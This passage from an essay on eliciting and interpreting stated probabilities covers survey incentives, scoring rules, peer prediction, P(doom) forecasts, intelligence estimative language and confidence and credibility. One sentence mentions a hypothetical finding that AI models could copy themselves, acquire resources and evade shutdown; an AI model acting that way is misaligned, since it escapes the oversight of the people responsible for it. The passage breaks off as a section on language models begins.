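| 2008 only, paid | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008 only, appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

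Payment removed almost half of the bias across the two surveys, and the free appeal worked about as well as paying $2 an answer. The exact sizes are uncertain. The 5.4-point drop has a standard error of 2.6, so the real effect could be close to zero or as large as ten points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found much the same thing in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, which reports one experiment in a 2008 election survey and another with online workers in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers cut the gap between Republicans and Democrats by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. Evidently some of the people who gave partisan answers when unpaid knew that they didn't know the answer.

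One reading of these results is that the free answers were insincere. Another is that people were sincere both times but took more trouble when accuracy mattered. The evidence in the surveys points both ways:

- The median time on a screen was 9 seconds without an incentive, 30 seconds with money and 22 seconds with the appeal. That suggests more thought, although the last two groups had longer instructions to read, which may account for much of the difference.
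- Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Without incentives, the well-informed were the more biased, and with incentives this pattern disappeared. That suggests that some of them had known the inconvenient answer, or could easily have worked it out.
- The appeal barely changed the share of correct answers, which went from 33.2% to 33.5%. It mainly replaced convenient errors with inconvenient ones. People who had been hiding the truth would have become more accurate when they stopped hiding it, so these people were probably guessing, and the appeal made them guess in a less partisan way.

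The third pattern fits neither reading well. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate can infer that it must be high because a Republican is in charge. She isn't lying about her credence, because she hardly has one until somebody asks. Prior and colleagues attribute the convenient answers to some mixture of cheerleading, strategy and lazy inference, without trying to separate them.

About half of the partisan bias remained when respondents were paid, and that half may be sincere. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a later study in the *American Journal of Political Science* that found mostly genuine differences of belief. The studies may disagree less than they seem to, since saying that half of the gap is real is the same as saying that half isn't. Either way, a listener can't assume that an unpaid answer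 on a partisan subject is the speaker's best estimate. In the 2008 survey, mentioning Bush in the question increased the bias somewhat and appeared to halve the effect of the incentives, though the change in the incentives' effect could be due to chance.

### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

Paying for an honest probability is harder than offering $2 for a correct answer, which anyone can understand. If the payment is based on the Brier score, honesty is the best strategy only for people who want as much money as possible on average. Someone who dislikes risk can do better by moving her answer towards 50%, because an answer of exactly 50% earns the same payment whatever happens.

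In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui solve this by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter calculates the participant's Brier score on the question, then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The participant wins the prize if her score is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. Honesty gives her the best chance of winning, and everyone prefers a better chance of the same prize, however they feel about risk.

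In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to this rule as they should. They couldn't observe participants' credences, so they asked about objective probabilities that the participants already knew. Anyone who had learned that a chance was 20% and then reported 30% was misreporting.

The 2020 version of the study *Belief Elicitation* found that more than 40% of reports were false when participants had full information about how the rule would pay them. Only 15% of participants told the truth every time. The false reports tended towards 50%. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the figures, and releasing the information gradually also made them less truthful.

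The arithmetic of the rule suggests why. Suppose Tara knows that 20 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. These are her chances of winning the prize:

| Her report | If the ball is red | If it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If Tara moves from 20% to 30%, she gains 15 points in one case and loses 5 in the other. But the case in which she loses is four times as likely, so on average she is one point worse off. Someone who sees these figures but doesn't weight them properly by probability will move towards 50%, while someone who never sees them has no reason to.

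Danz and colleagues found direct evidence for this kind of explanation. They had people choose directly among the sets of incentives, without reporting a probability, and most did not pick the one the theory says is best. So the errors seem to come from the payment scheme rather than from confusion about the question. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the lean towards the centre, but it uses the original data, so it checks the analysis without showing that new participants would behave the same way.

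This makes it hard to tell whether a speaker who reports 54% really means it. A speaker with a credence of 60% could easily give the same report because of a pull towards 50%, and the experimenter would have paid for a distorted answer.

The two sets of experiments can be reconciled by looking at participants' motives. In the partisan surveys, people had a motive to give the wrong answer, and a simple payment gave them a stronger motive to give the right one. Participants reading a known probability off a screen have no such motive, so a payment can only help by keeping them attentive, and a complicated one can confuse them. In both cases, asking for accuracy without giving any figures worked at least as well as paying. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares the binarized rule and a version of the random-price method with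 asking people what they think without paying them. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the comparison shows that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods don't always lead to better data.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

All of these payments require the experimenter to know the answer, so they wouldn't work for a question about the murder of a medieval king. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody will ever know the correct one. It compares people's answers with their predictions of each other's answers.

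Suppose an organiser puts the question of the king to a large group of historians:

1. Each historian answers "yes, he was murdered" or "no".
2. Each also predicts what percentage of the group will answer "yes".
3. The organiser divides the actual share of each answer by its average predicted share. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the information score for everyone who gave that answer. (The average is a geometric one, which means averaging the logarithms of the predictions.)
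4. The organiser adds a second score for the prediction, which is zero if it was exactly right and negative otherwise.

If 40% of the historians say "yes" and the average prediction for "yes" was 25%, each historian who says "yes" gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. If the average prediction for "no" was 75%, each of the 60% who say "no" gets ln(0.60/0.75) = ln 0.8, or about −0.22. So the historians who say "yes" get a higher score, even though most say "no".

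This makes people honest because a person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what other people think. Suppose the historians all start out believing that either 40% or 10% of their colleagues accept the murder, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, a historian who accepts it herself gives the higher figure a probability of 80%, so she predicts that 34% will say "yes". A historian who rejects it gives the higher figure only 40%, and predicts 22%.

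The believer knows that she is in a minority either way. But she also knows that most of her colleagues lack her piece of evidence and will therefore predict too few "yes" answers, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Her colleague who rejects the murder expects the same of "no". If everyone else is honest, their expected information scores are:

| The historian's real view | If she says "yes" | If she says "no" |
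|---|---|---|
| He was murdered | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| He wasn't | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Each does better by telling the truth. Paying people to agree with the majority would instead have pushed the believers towards "no", and Prelec designed his score to avoid this.

The method depends on several assumptions. The historians must start from the same beliefs about how opinion might divide, and differ only because of what each has concluded about the king. Prelec's organiser doesn't have to know those starting beliefs. The group must be large enough that one person's answer doesn't noticeably change the shares, and every historian must expect the others to be honest. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with three people, though it seems to depend heavily on the shared starting beliefs.

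That last assumption makes the babbling equilibrium possible again. If all the historians answer by tossing a coin and predict 50%, every answer is exactly as common as people expected, and everyone scores zero. No single historian can improve on that by being honest. If the organiser gives the two scores equal weight, the historians can't raise their average score even by all being honest, because the average total is always zero. Giving predictions less weight would let the group score higher by being honest, but tossing coins would still be an equilibrium, and it takes less effort. The historians could also all swap "yes" and "no" without changing anyone's score, much as Sally could have said "swordfish" to mean that her ability was high.

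### Paying people to match each other

In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, each historian gives only her own answer. The organiser, who must already know how the historians' opinions are correlated, uses that answer to forecast what another historian will say. Here the forecast probability that a randomly chosen colleague says "yes" is 34% if the historian answers "yes" and 22% if she answers "no". The organiser then scores the forecast against the colleague's actual answer, using the Brier score.

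If the others are honest, 34% is a believer's own estimate, so saying "yes" gives her the best expected score. Under the Brier score, lying would worsen it by (0.34 − 0.22)² = 0.0144, or $1.44 if the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times her score.

Collusion pays far more than that. If every historian says "no", each is in effect forecasting a 22% chance of a "yes", and because no one says "yes", each scores 0.048. Honest historians average 0.185. Colluders therefore collect about $95 each, against about $81.50 for telling the truth. Babbling is the most profitable thing the group can do, and anyone who says "yes" instead earns less.

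Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to forecasts. Forecasters earn more the better they predict each other's forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that this method produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did in some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They add that it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and forecasters have no better way to guess what the others will say than to estimate the truth themselves.

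When those assumptions fail, the payments can reward forecasters for matching each other instead of reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, but expects the others to say 1%, earns most by saying 1%. If everyone expects the others to say 54%, they all earn most by saying 54%, whatever the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a realistic version of this, in which forecasters could start from the median published by an earlier tournament and adjust it slightly.

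Reciprocal scoring can therefore produce very precise answers that contain no information. Forecasters who all remember the last median can match it to two decimal places. Prelec's method, by contrast, handles fine distinctions poorly. If 1,000 people choose among 101 whole percentages, each option gets about ten answers on average. Chance will often move that by three in either direction, so an answer could easily be a third more common than people predicted. The method also relies on people with different opinions making different predictions about others, and somebody who is 54% sure will predict almost the same things as somebody who is 55% sure. If their predictions differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the peer-prediction payment above would penalise a switch from one answer to the other by a hundredth of a cent.

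*Collective Revelation* describes a mechanism for getting truthful estimates of quantities with no known answer, such as how common a disease is, and it allows for some experts being better informed than others. This mechanism might reward a stated number more directly. But any payment that rises smoothly to a peak at the honest answer is almost flat near the peak, so a small misreport costs very little, as with bets. None of these schemes gives a speaker much reason to decide between 54% and 55%.

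### Probabilities of human extinction from AI

People put numbers even on unanswerable questions, such as whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Participants in that debate call the probability P(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists estimates of 95–100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, every estimate below 100% could still have been right.

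The most careful attempt to collect such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with reciprocal scoring for the questions that nobody could settle in time. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from practically zero to 1%.

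Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these figures. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic:

- She can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large accidents, but none of these tells anyone much about whether engineers could lose control of a machine cleverer than they are.
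- She can calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand how size and frequency are related. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
- She can ask for trust in her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they note that the forecasters' written reasons in the tournament were mostly ordinary speculation.

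They accept that private organisations may find such forecasts useful, but set a higher standard for governments, which owe people a justification before restricting them. Their argument requires only that the forecasts be too poorly supported to justify such restrictions, not that they be meaningless.

They also suspect that the numbers are too high, for two reasons. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high P(doom) seems to have become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. The second reason suggests the kind of insincerity that the partisan surveys measured, but a researcher can't test for it as they did, because there is no known correct answer to pay for. She could try the free appeal for accuracy, although the appeal in the 2008 survey also told people that they would learn how many answers they had got right, which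 she couldn't promise here. Prelec's method might help to show whether people in one community mean what they say about the risk. It would work poorly for comparing believers with sceptics, because they start from different beliefs, and money may matter less to respondents than their standing among friends. If the numbers are high because of who chooses to enter the field, everybody may be answering honestly, and paying for honesty won't help.

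Another of their reasons for suspecting inflation seems weaker. If a forecaster feels unable to choose between 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, scoring rules reward her for stating the average, 2.8%, although the middle of her range lies between 0.1% and 1%. But if she really gives the four figures equal weight, 2.8% is her credence and the right number for calculating expected losses. As with the unfamiliar coin, her listener can't tell from that figure how unsure of it she is.

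### Whether a good record elsewhere counts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a superforecaster's good record on other forecasts doesn't show that her estimate of a tiny risk can be trusted, because nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

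Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would suffice under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with less than a 1% chance, and an organiser could ask about those alone. Catching a gross exaggerator takes even fewer questions. If somebody gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, she is probably overestimating, because accurate forecasts of 1% would produce that result only one time in 20.

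A listener can therefore find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general. It is harder to find out whether she exaggerates this particular risk, and the critics' case is stronger here. Cosmos Institute argues that a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because she has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and about 17% of them happened. She developed that skill on questions with short deadlines, plenty of precedents and regular correction. Extinction from AI has none of these, so her calibration on elections "tells us nothing" about her P(doom).

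A forecaster's record on other questions seems to tell us at least something about their estimates on unfamiliar ones. Defenders of such estimates argue that good forecasters have general habits, such as looking for base rates and not being carried away by a vivid story, which should help at least a little. A record can also count against someone. A person whose everyday forecasts of 10% are badly wrong is in no position to claim to know that a risk is one in ten billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a small concession, saying that anyone who gives weight to the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that experts on a subject forecast worse than people with training in forecasting. This evidence from other questions may be a reason to lean towards 0.38% over 3%, but it can hardly be a reason to distinguish 0.38% from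 0.5%.

Cosmos Institute also points out that no outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong. But the same is true of any single forecast, including the one about the ceasefire, which can be scored only as part of a large set. The essay then claims that a statement that can't be wrong about the world tells a listener nothing about it. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, 30% would be wrong if the evidence supported 3%, whether or not anyone observed the outcome. That gives the number a meaning but doesn't make it easier to check, because there is no agreed method for working out what the evidence supports.

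### Using a number to find a disagreement

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, makes a more modest case for the numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that both groups in the tournament might be wrong, and that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. But he argues that people who debate policy already rely on some idea of the risk, and that without figures it is hard to see where they differ. Someone who says "I take the risk seriously" could put it at 0.1% or at 25%.

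Those were the typical figures for two groups in a follow-up project, one worried about AI and the other sceptical. The 22 participants spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their views. The organisers had hoped that differing expectations about the next few years would explain the gap. They asked each side how much various events before 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to even the best of these questions could be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points.

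This partly supports the critics, because evidence from the near future probably won't show who is right. But asking for numbers also revealed agreement that words had hidden. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. "Very bad" here includes some disasters short of extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 25% and 0.1%. Even so, the sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous, and differed from the worried group mainly in thinking the danger was further away.

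A listener would have learned all of this even if the groups had chosen from a short list of ranges, such as "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%", instead of giving exact figures. A few defenders of P(doom) make the same point, and value the question mostly because it separates people who are very confident either way from everybody in between.

Conditional forecasts also allow a partial check on whether people mean their numbers. The sceptics said that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. If that happened, anyone could ask the sceptics for a new estimate and see whether it had risen tenfold. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. If it never comes, they would have to lower their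 estimate to about 0.09% to be consistent, and a change that small would be hard to detect.

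## What listeners take from probability words and from exact numbers

Vague words can mislead the person who has to act on them. In February 1961, two weeks after John F. Kennedy became president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Several of their 17 conclusions were discouraging. They called the personnel and the plans for supply "marginal at best", and said that without a popular uprising or reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They ended by saying the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

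*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people understood the phrase. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant it as a warning, much as a C on a test means a "fair" performance. He told a historian 15 years later that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, recalled that he also read it as a warning. But the commandant of the Marine Corps thought it meant that the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan and wondered, after the invasion failed, why nobody had warned him.

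The 30% comes from the memory of a man still troubled by the disaster, so it may be too low. It also refers to an earlier plan to land near the city of Trinidad. Kennedy thought that plan too conspicuous, so in March the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which the Chiefs liked less.

The Chiefs may also have been vague out of tact. According to Bates and Rosenbloom (1998), in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, Gray's committee was fairly pessimistic, but the Chiefs toned down its doubts because the operation belonged to the CIA and they saw their role as briefing rather than advising. Kennedy's new team didn't know this and took the lack of criticism for approval. Later that month, officers inspected the exiles' training camp, put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15, and said the attack would fail without surprise. That implies at most a 15% chance of success. The Chiefs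 still told Kennedy that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success.

So percentages would have helped only if the Chiefs had been willing to pass them on. Kennedy also hardly needed an exact number, since "it will probably fail" would have corrected his mistake just as well as "30%".

### Kent's five categories

The CIA had run into this problem ten years earlier. In March 1951, its Board of National Estimates called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for intelligence officers, Sherman Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, shocked the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had all agreed to the wording, but when Kent asked them for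 their odds, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them anyway. Their second attempt started from the odds and had five categories:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
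| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" for things that nobody could put odds on, and wanted writers to stop strengthening it with words like "serious" and "distinct".

Kent saw problems even with this short list. He admitted that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended, since such a chance is highly significant. He also noticed that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it is likely" works out to only 56%, although writers usually add "we believe" out of modesty, without meaning to change the odds.

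Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He disagreed, but conceded that probably as many readers as writers were poets, and that these readers would miss his exact meaning however carefully he expressed it. Specialists also had their own codes, and the CIA's photo interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable". The CIA editors who later republished Kent's essay noted that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

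American agencies continued to issue lists of approved phrases. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's list required analysts and readers to remember 34 terms. In its 2015 guidance, the agency says it doesn't condone using percentages to express likelihood.

### How far apart readers are

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other phrases. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

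The average meanings people give these phrases are also unevenly spaced. In 1990, Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined many surveys of such phrases. Their figures, as quoted by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, show that people take "likely" to mean about 69% and "unlikely" about 16%, although a symmetrical scale would put "unlikely" at 31%. People take "very likely" to mean 85% and "almost certain" only 86%, so a writer's choice between these two tells readers almost nothing.

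Readers also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people took the same words to mean a higher probability when the event was common, and others in which they did so when the event had serious consequences. For instance, people thought "possible" meant a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. They may have assumed that the speaker was breaking bad news gently. This adjustment makes sense if the speaker is being tactful, but it is a mistake if she meant the word in its usual sense.

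Readers can misinterpret probability words even when their definitions are published. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads such phrases in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's estimates were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came nearer to the official meanings when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

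### A hundred options instead of four

If readers need numbers next to the words, a writer might as well leave out the words. Scott Alexander argues this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines an expert who says that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase describes their chances of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by then, though the three probabilities are very different. She could invent more phrases and explain how they differ, or she could just say "about 5%". "Likely" and "unlikely" give her two options, adding "very" and "somewhat" makes four, and whole percentages give her about a hundred.

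This comparison slightly understates what words can convey. Kent's list of acceptable phrases includes "chances a little better" than even, which describes 54% rather well. People can combine words freely, and a listener who wants more detail can ask for it.

A speaker with a hundred options may also convey less than that many options allow. Suppose Vera's credences are spread evenly over the scale, but the number she says may be up to ten points too high or too low, with every error equally likely. When she says 54%, her listener learns only that her credence is between 44% and 64%. That range covers a fifth of the scale, so he learns roughly as much as he would if she chose from five words that everyone understood in the same way. He would learn no more if she gave her answers to one decimal place, even though she would then have a thousand options.

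But the better argument for percentages is that people understand probability words differently. When Vera gives a percentage, the only error comes from turning her feeling into a number. If she says "possible" instead, her listener has to turn the word into a rough probability, which adds a second error that could be far larger. A percentage avoids that second error even if it is imprecise.

Alexander also says that when superforecasters give a figure like 23%, the extra digit adds information. That goes a little beyond the rounding tests by Friedman and colleagues, which showed that distinguishing 20% from 30% helps but did not show that distinguishing 22% from 23% does.

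Exact numbers can also leave a listener feeling worse informed. In 2011, American intelligence officers thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was. According to Friedman, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95% and the agency's deputy director said about 60%. Sceptical review teams gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%, and others reportedly said 70% or 80%. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and later said that the figures had disguised uncertainty.

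Obama had a point, because he couldn't learn from the numbers why his advisers disagreed or whom to trust. But they disagreed before anyone put a figure on it. Under Kent's scheme, the officials who said 70%, 75% and 80% would all have written "probable", and Obama would have lost nothing. If everyone above 50% had written "likely", though, he might not have known that two senior CIA officers were 35 points apart. That gap wouldn't have affected his decision if he thought the raid was worth ordering at a 30% chance, since all the estimates were at least that high.

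### What the second digit seems to claim

Two people who say 50% about an unfamiliar coin may know very different amounts about it, and Alexander sees nothing wrong with that. He compares it to answering "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Excellent studies support the first answer, while the second relies on nobody having suggested a link. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

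People have a convention for how exactly to take a number, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues summarise, including work by the linguist Manfred Krifka. They treat multiples of five as round and usually take them to be approximate, so "a 65% chance of rain" means roughly 65%. They hear a number like 52 as exact. A speaker can round 52 to 50 without misleading anyone, but saying "52" when the value is 50 can seem dishonest. Speakers also choose round numbers when they don't know the exact value and don't want to commit to one.

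The philosopher Paul Grice suggested a reason for this. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs, and don't say things they lack evidence for. If a woman tells her friend that a walk takes "57 minutes" rather than "about an hour", the friend will assume that she has timed it or that the three minutes matter. By the same reasoning, a listener who hears "54%" will assume that the speaker has grounds for saying 54% rather than 50%.

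A listener could learn how definite a speaker's estimate is from whether the stated number is round. Suppose half of all speakers have a definite estimate and state it exactly, and the other half have only a rough idea and always round to a multiple of five. One in five definite estimates will be a multiple of five anyway. A speaker who says 54% therefore certainly has a definite estimate, while the probability that a speaker who says 55% has one is 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%.

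Speakers with only a rough idea can also say 54%. If half of them start choosing unround numbers to sound well informed, the chance that an unround number reflects a definite estimate falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If they all choose their last digits as evenly as speakers with definite estimates do, it falls to 50%, and the listener learns nothing from the form of the number. The convention therefore lasts only while most people follow it without an incentive. They may do so because needless precision can sound pedantic.

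Speakers can be tempted to abuse the convention, because precision can make them more convincing. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people treat the precision of an estimate as a sign of the speaker's confidence. This is slightly odd with "54%", because a speaker who gives that number hardly knows whether the event will happen. Her listener may think she is very unsure about the event but very sure of the number.

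This makes it hard for an honest speaker to choose a number if she leans slightly towards yes and has nothing more exact in mind. Saying 50% hides her leaning, and saying 54% suggests a calculation she hasn't done. She can add how far she would expect the figure to move, as Lewis recommends, or say "slightly better than even", which may be more accurate here than the number.

### The same odds in words and in percentages

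Intelligence officials have long worried that numbers look too rigorous. A 2007 American intelligence estimate said that exact ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues tested how national security professionals respond to odds given as numbers. They studied 407 students on two military education programmes, most of them officers of roughly colonel's rank, and a large online sample of the American public.

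In one experiment, participants read about a possible hostage rescue, drone strike or aid to foreign troops. Some read the odds in words and others in percentages. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who read percentages should have been keener to act and less willing to wait.

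They weren't. The table shows how much their support for action changed when the odds were in numbers:

| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support | Chance of a gap this large if numbers had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group of officials | All | −0.10 | 49% |
| Main group of officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 | 3% |
| Second group of officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 | below 0.1% |
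| Online sample | All | −0.45 | below 0.1% |

The second group of officials was also more willing to wait, with an average rating of 4.11 against 3.14. Participants who read percentages felt only slightly more confident in their decisions, and that difference could have been due to chance.

These results are evidence against the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, but the evidence that numbers make officials cautious is weaker than it looks. The main group showed no clear overall effect across the scenarios, and the second group read only the hostage scenario.

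The words and the percentages may also have meant different things to the participants. One version of the hostage story said the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians, while the other gave a 35% chance of harm. On Mosteller and Youtz's figures, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The first version also said that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and that, if they were there, soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. The second put these chances at 65% and 80%. The percentages give the rescue a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance, while the usual readings of the words give it 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59%. So participants who read numbers may have been less keen on the raid because they were given worse odds.

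The experiment also can't show how people react to a figure like 54%, because it compared words with percentages that were all multiples of five. By convention, readers would have taken those round numbers as approximate.

In a second experiment, the participants made 61,901 judgements of their own about questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Half the participants, chosen at random, answered in percentages, and the rest chose from seven phrases. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven categories before scoring. The officials who used numbers still had Brier scores 14% worse, though the gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers assumed other meanings for the phrases.

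The people who used numbers did worse because they gave more extreme answers. Officials' percentages were an average of 26 points away from 50%, while their phrases were 19 points away. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a person who wants to admit a little doubt may start at 100% and come down to 95% or 90%, whereas the same person using words might pick "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80%. The worse results came mainly from the least accurate participants. Among those with better than median scores, numbers and words did about equally well.

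A larger study suggests that the choice between words and numbers matters less than people's overconfidence when using either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from NATO countries and their partners. When these officials said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. They were similarly overconfident whether they answered in words or in numbers. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer, and two minutes of training improved their judgements significantly.

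These were quick survey answers, so carefully prepared intelligence reports may be better. But a listener who hears "90%" from such an official, on questions like these, should assume a probability nearer 60%. That correction is about eight times the gap between 50% and 54%.

### Whether listeners allow for the fact that talk is free

A listener can make such a correction only if he knows the speaker's track record. Without it, stated confidence tends to impress him. Ulmer and colleagues note that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge holds up better.

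Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007) that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about the point she got wrong. Afterwards, a less confident witness could seem more believable than a more confident one. People were apparently judging how well the witness's confidence matched what she knew.

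This is the correct response under Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker who says "95%" is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be a boaster who says 95% about everything and is right 60% of the time. After one mistake, the probability that she is well calibrated falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. After one correct answer, it rises only to 61%. But a speaker who says 54%, as with the sushi restaurant, risks hardly any of her reputation on a single outcome, so a listener can't learn anything about the 4 in 54% this way.

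The penalty for misplaced confidence also depends on the listener seeing the mistake. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun studied how people judge advisers when information about their accuracy is easy or hard to get. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, but participants gave confident advisers who had been wrong low ratings for credibility. When the information was unavailable or cost something to obtain, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in paying to see a more confident adviser's record.

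Somebody who believes a 95% claim has little to gain by checking it, just as Ramsey's traveller won't walk far to ask the way if he is nearly sure of the road. But the adviser's record would have shown whether the 95% deserved belief. By taking the adviser's confidence as a reason not to check the record, these listeners protected the advisers whose records least justified their confidence.

On questions with no known answer, a confident speaker can't be shown to be wrong. If one dinner guest is 95% sure that a medieval king was murdered and another says 54%, Sah and colleagues' results suggest that the first will be more persuasive, even if the second has read more about it. The precision of 54% may make the second guest seem more expert, but it would do so even if she had made the number up. Their host could learn something about how far to trust each guest by asking both of them ten questions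 about the period whose answers he can look up, though he may not think to test the one who sounds sure.

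## How exact and how accurate language models' stated confidence is

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. They can also ask it the same question fifty times without it remembering earlier attempts, or examine the calculations that led to an answer.

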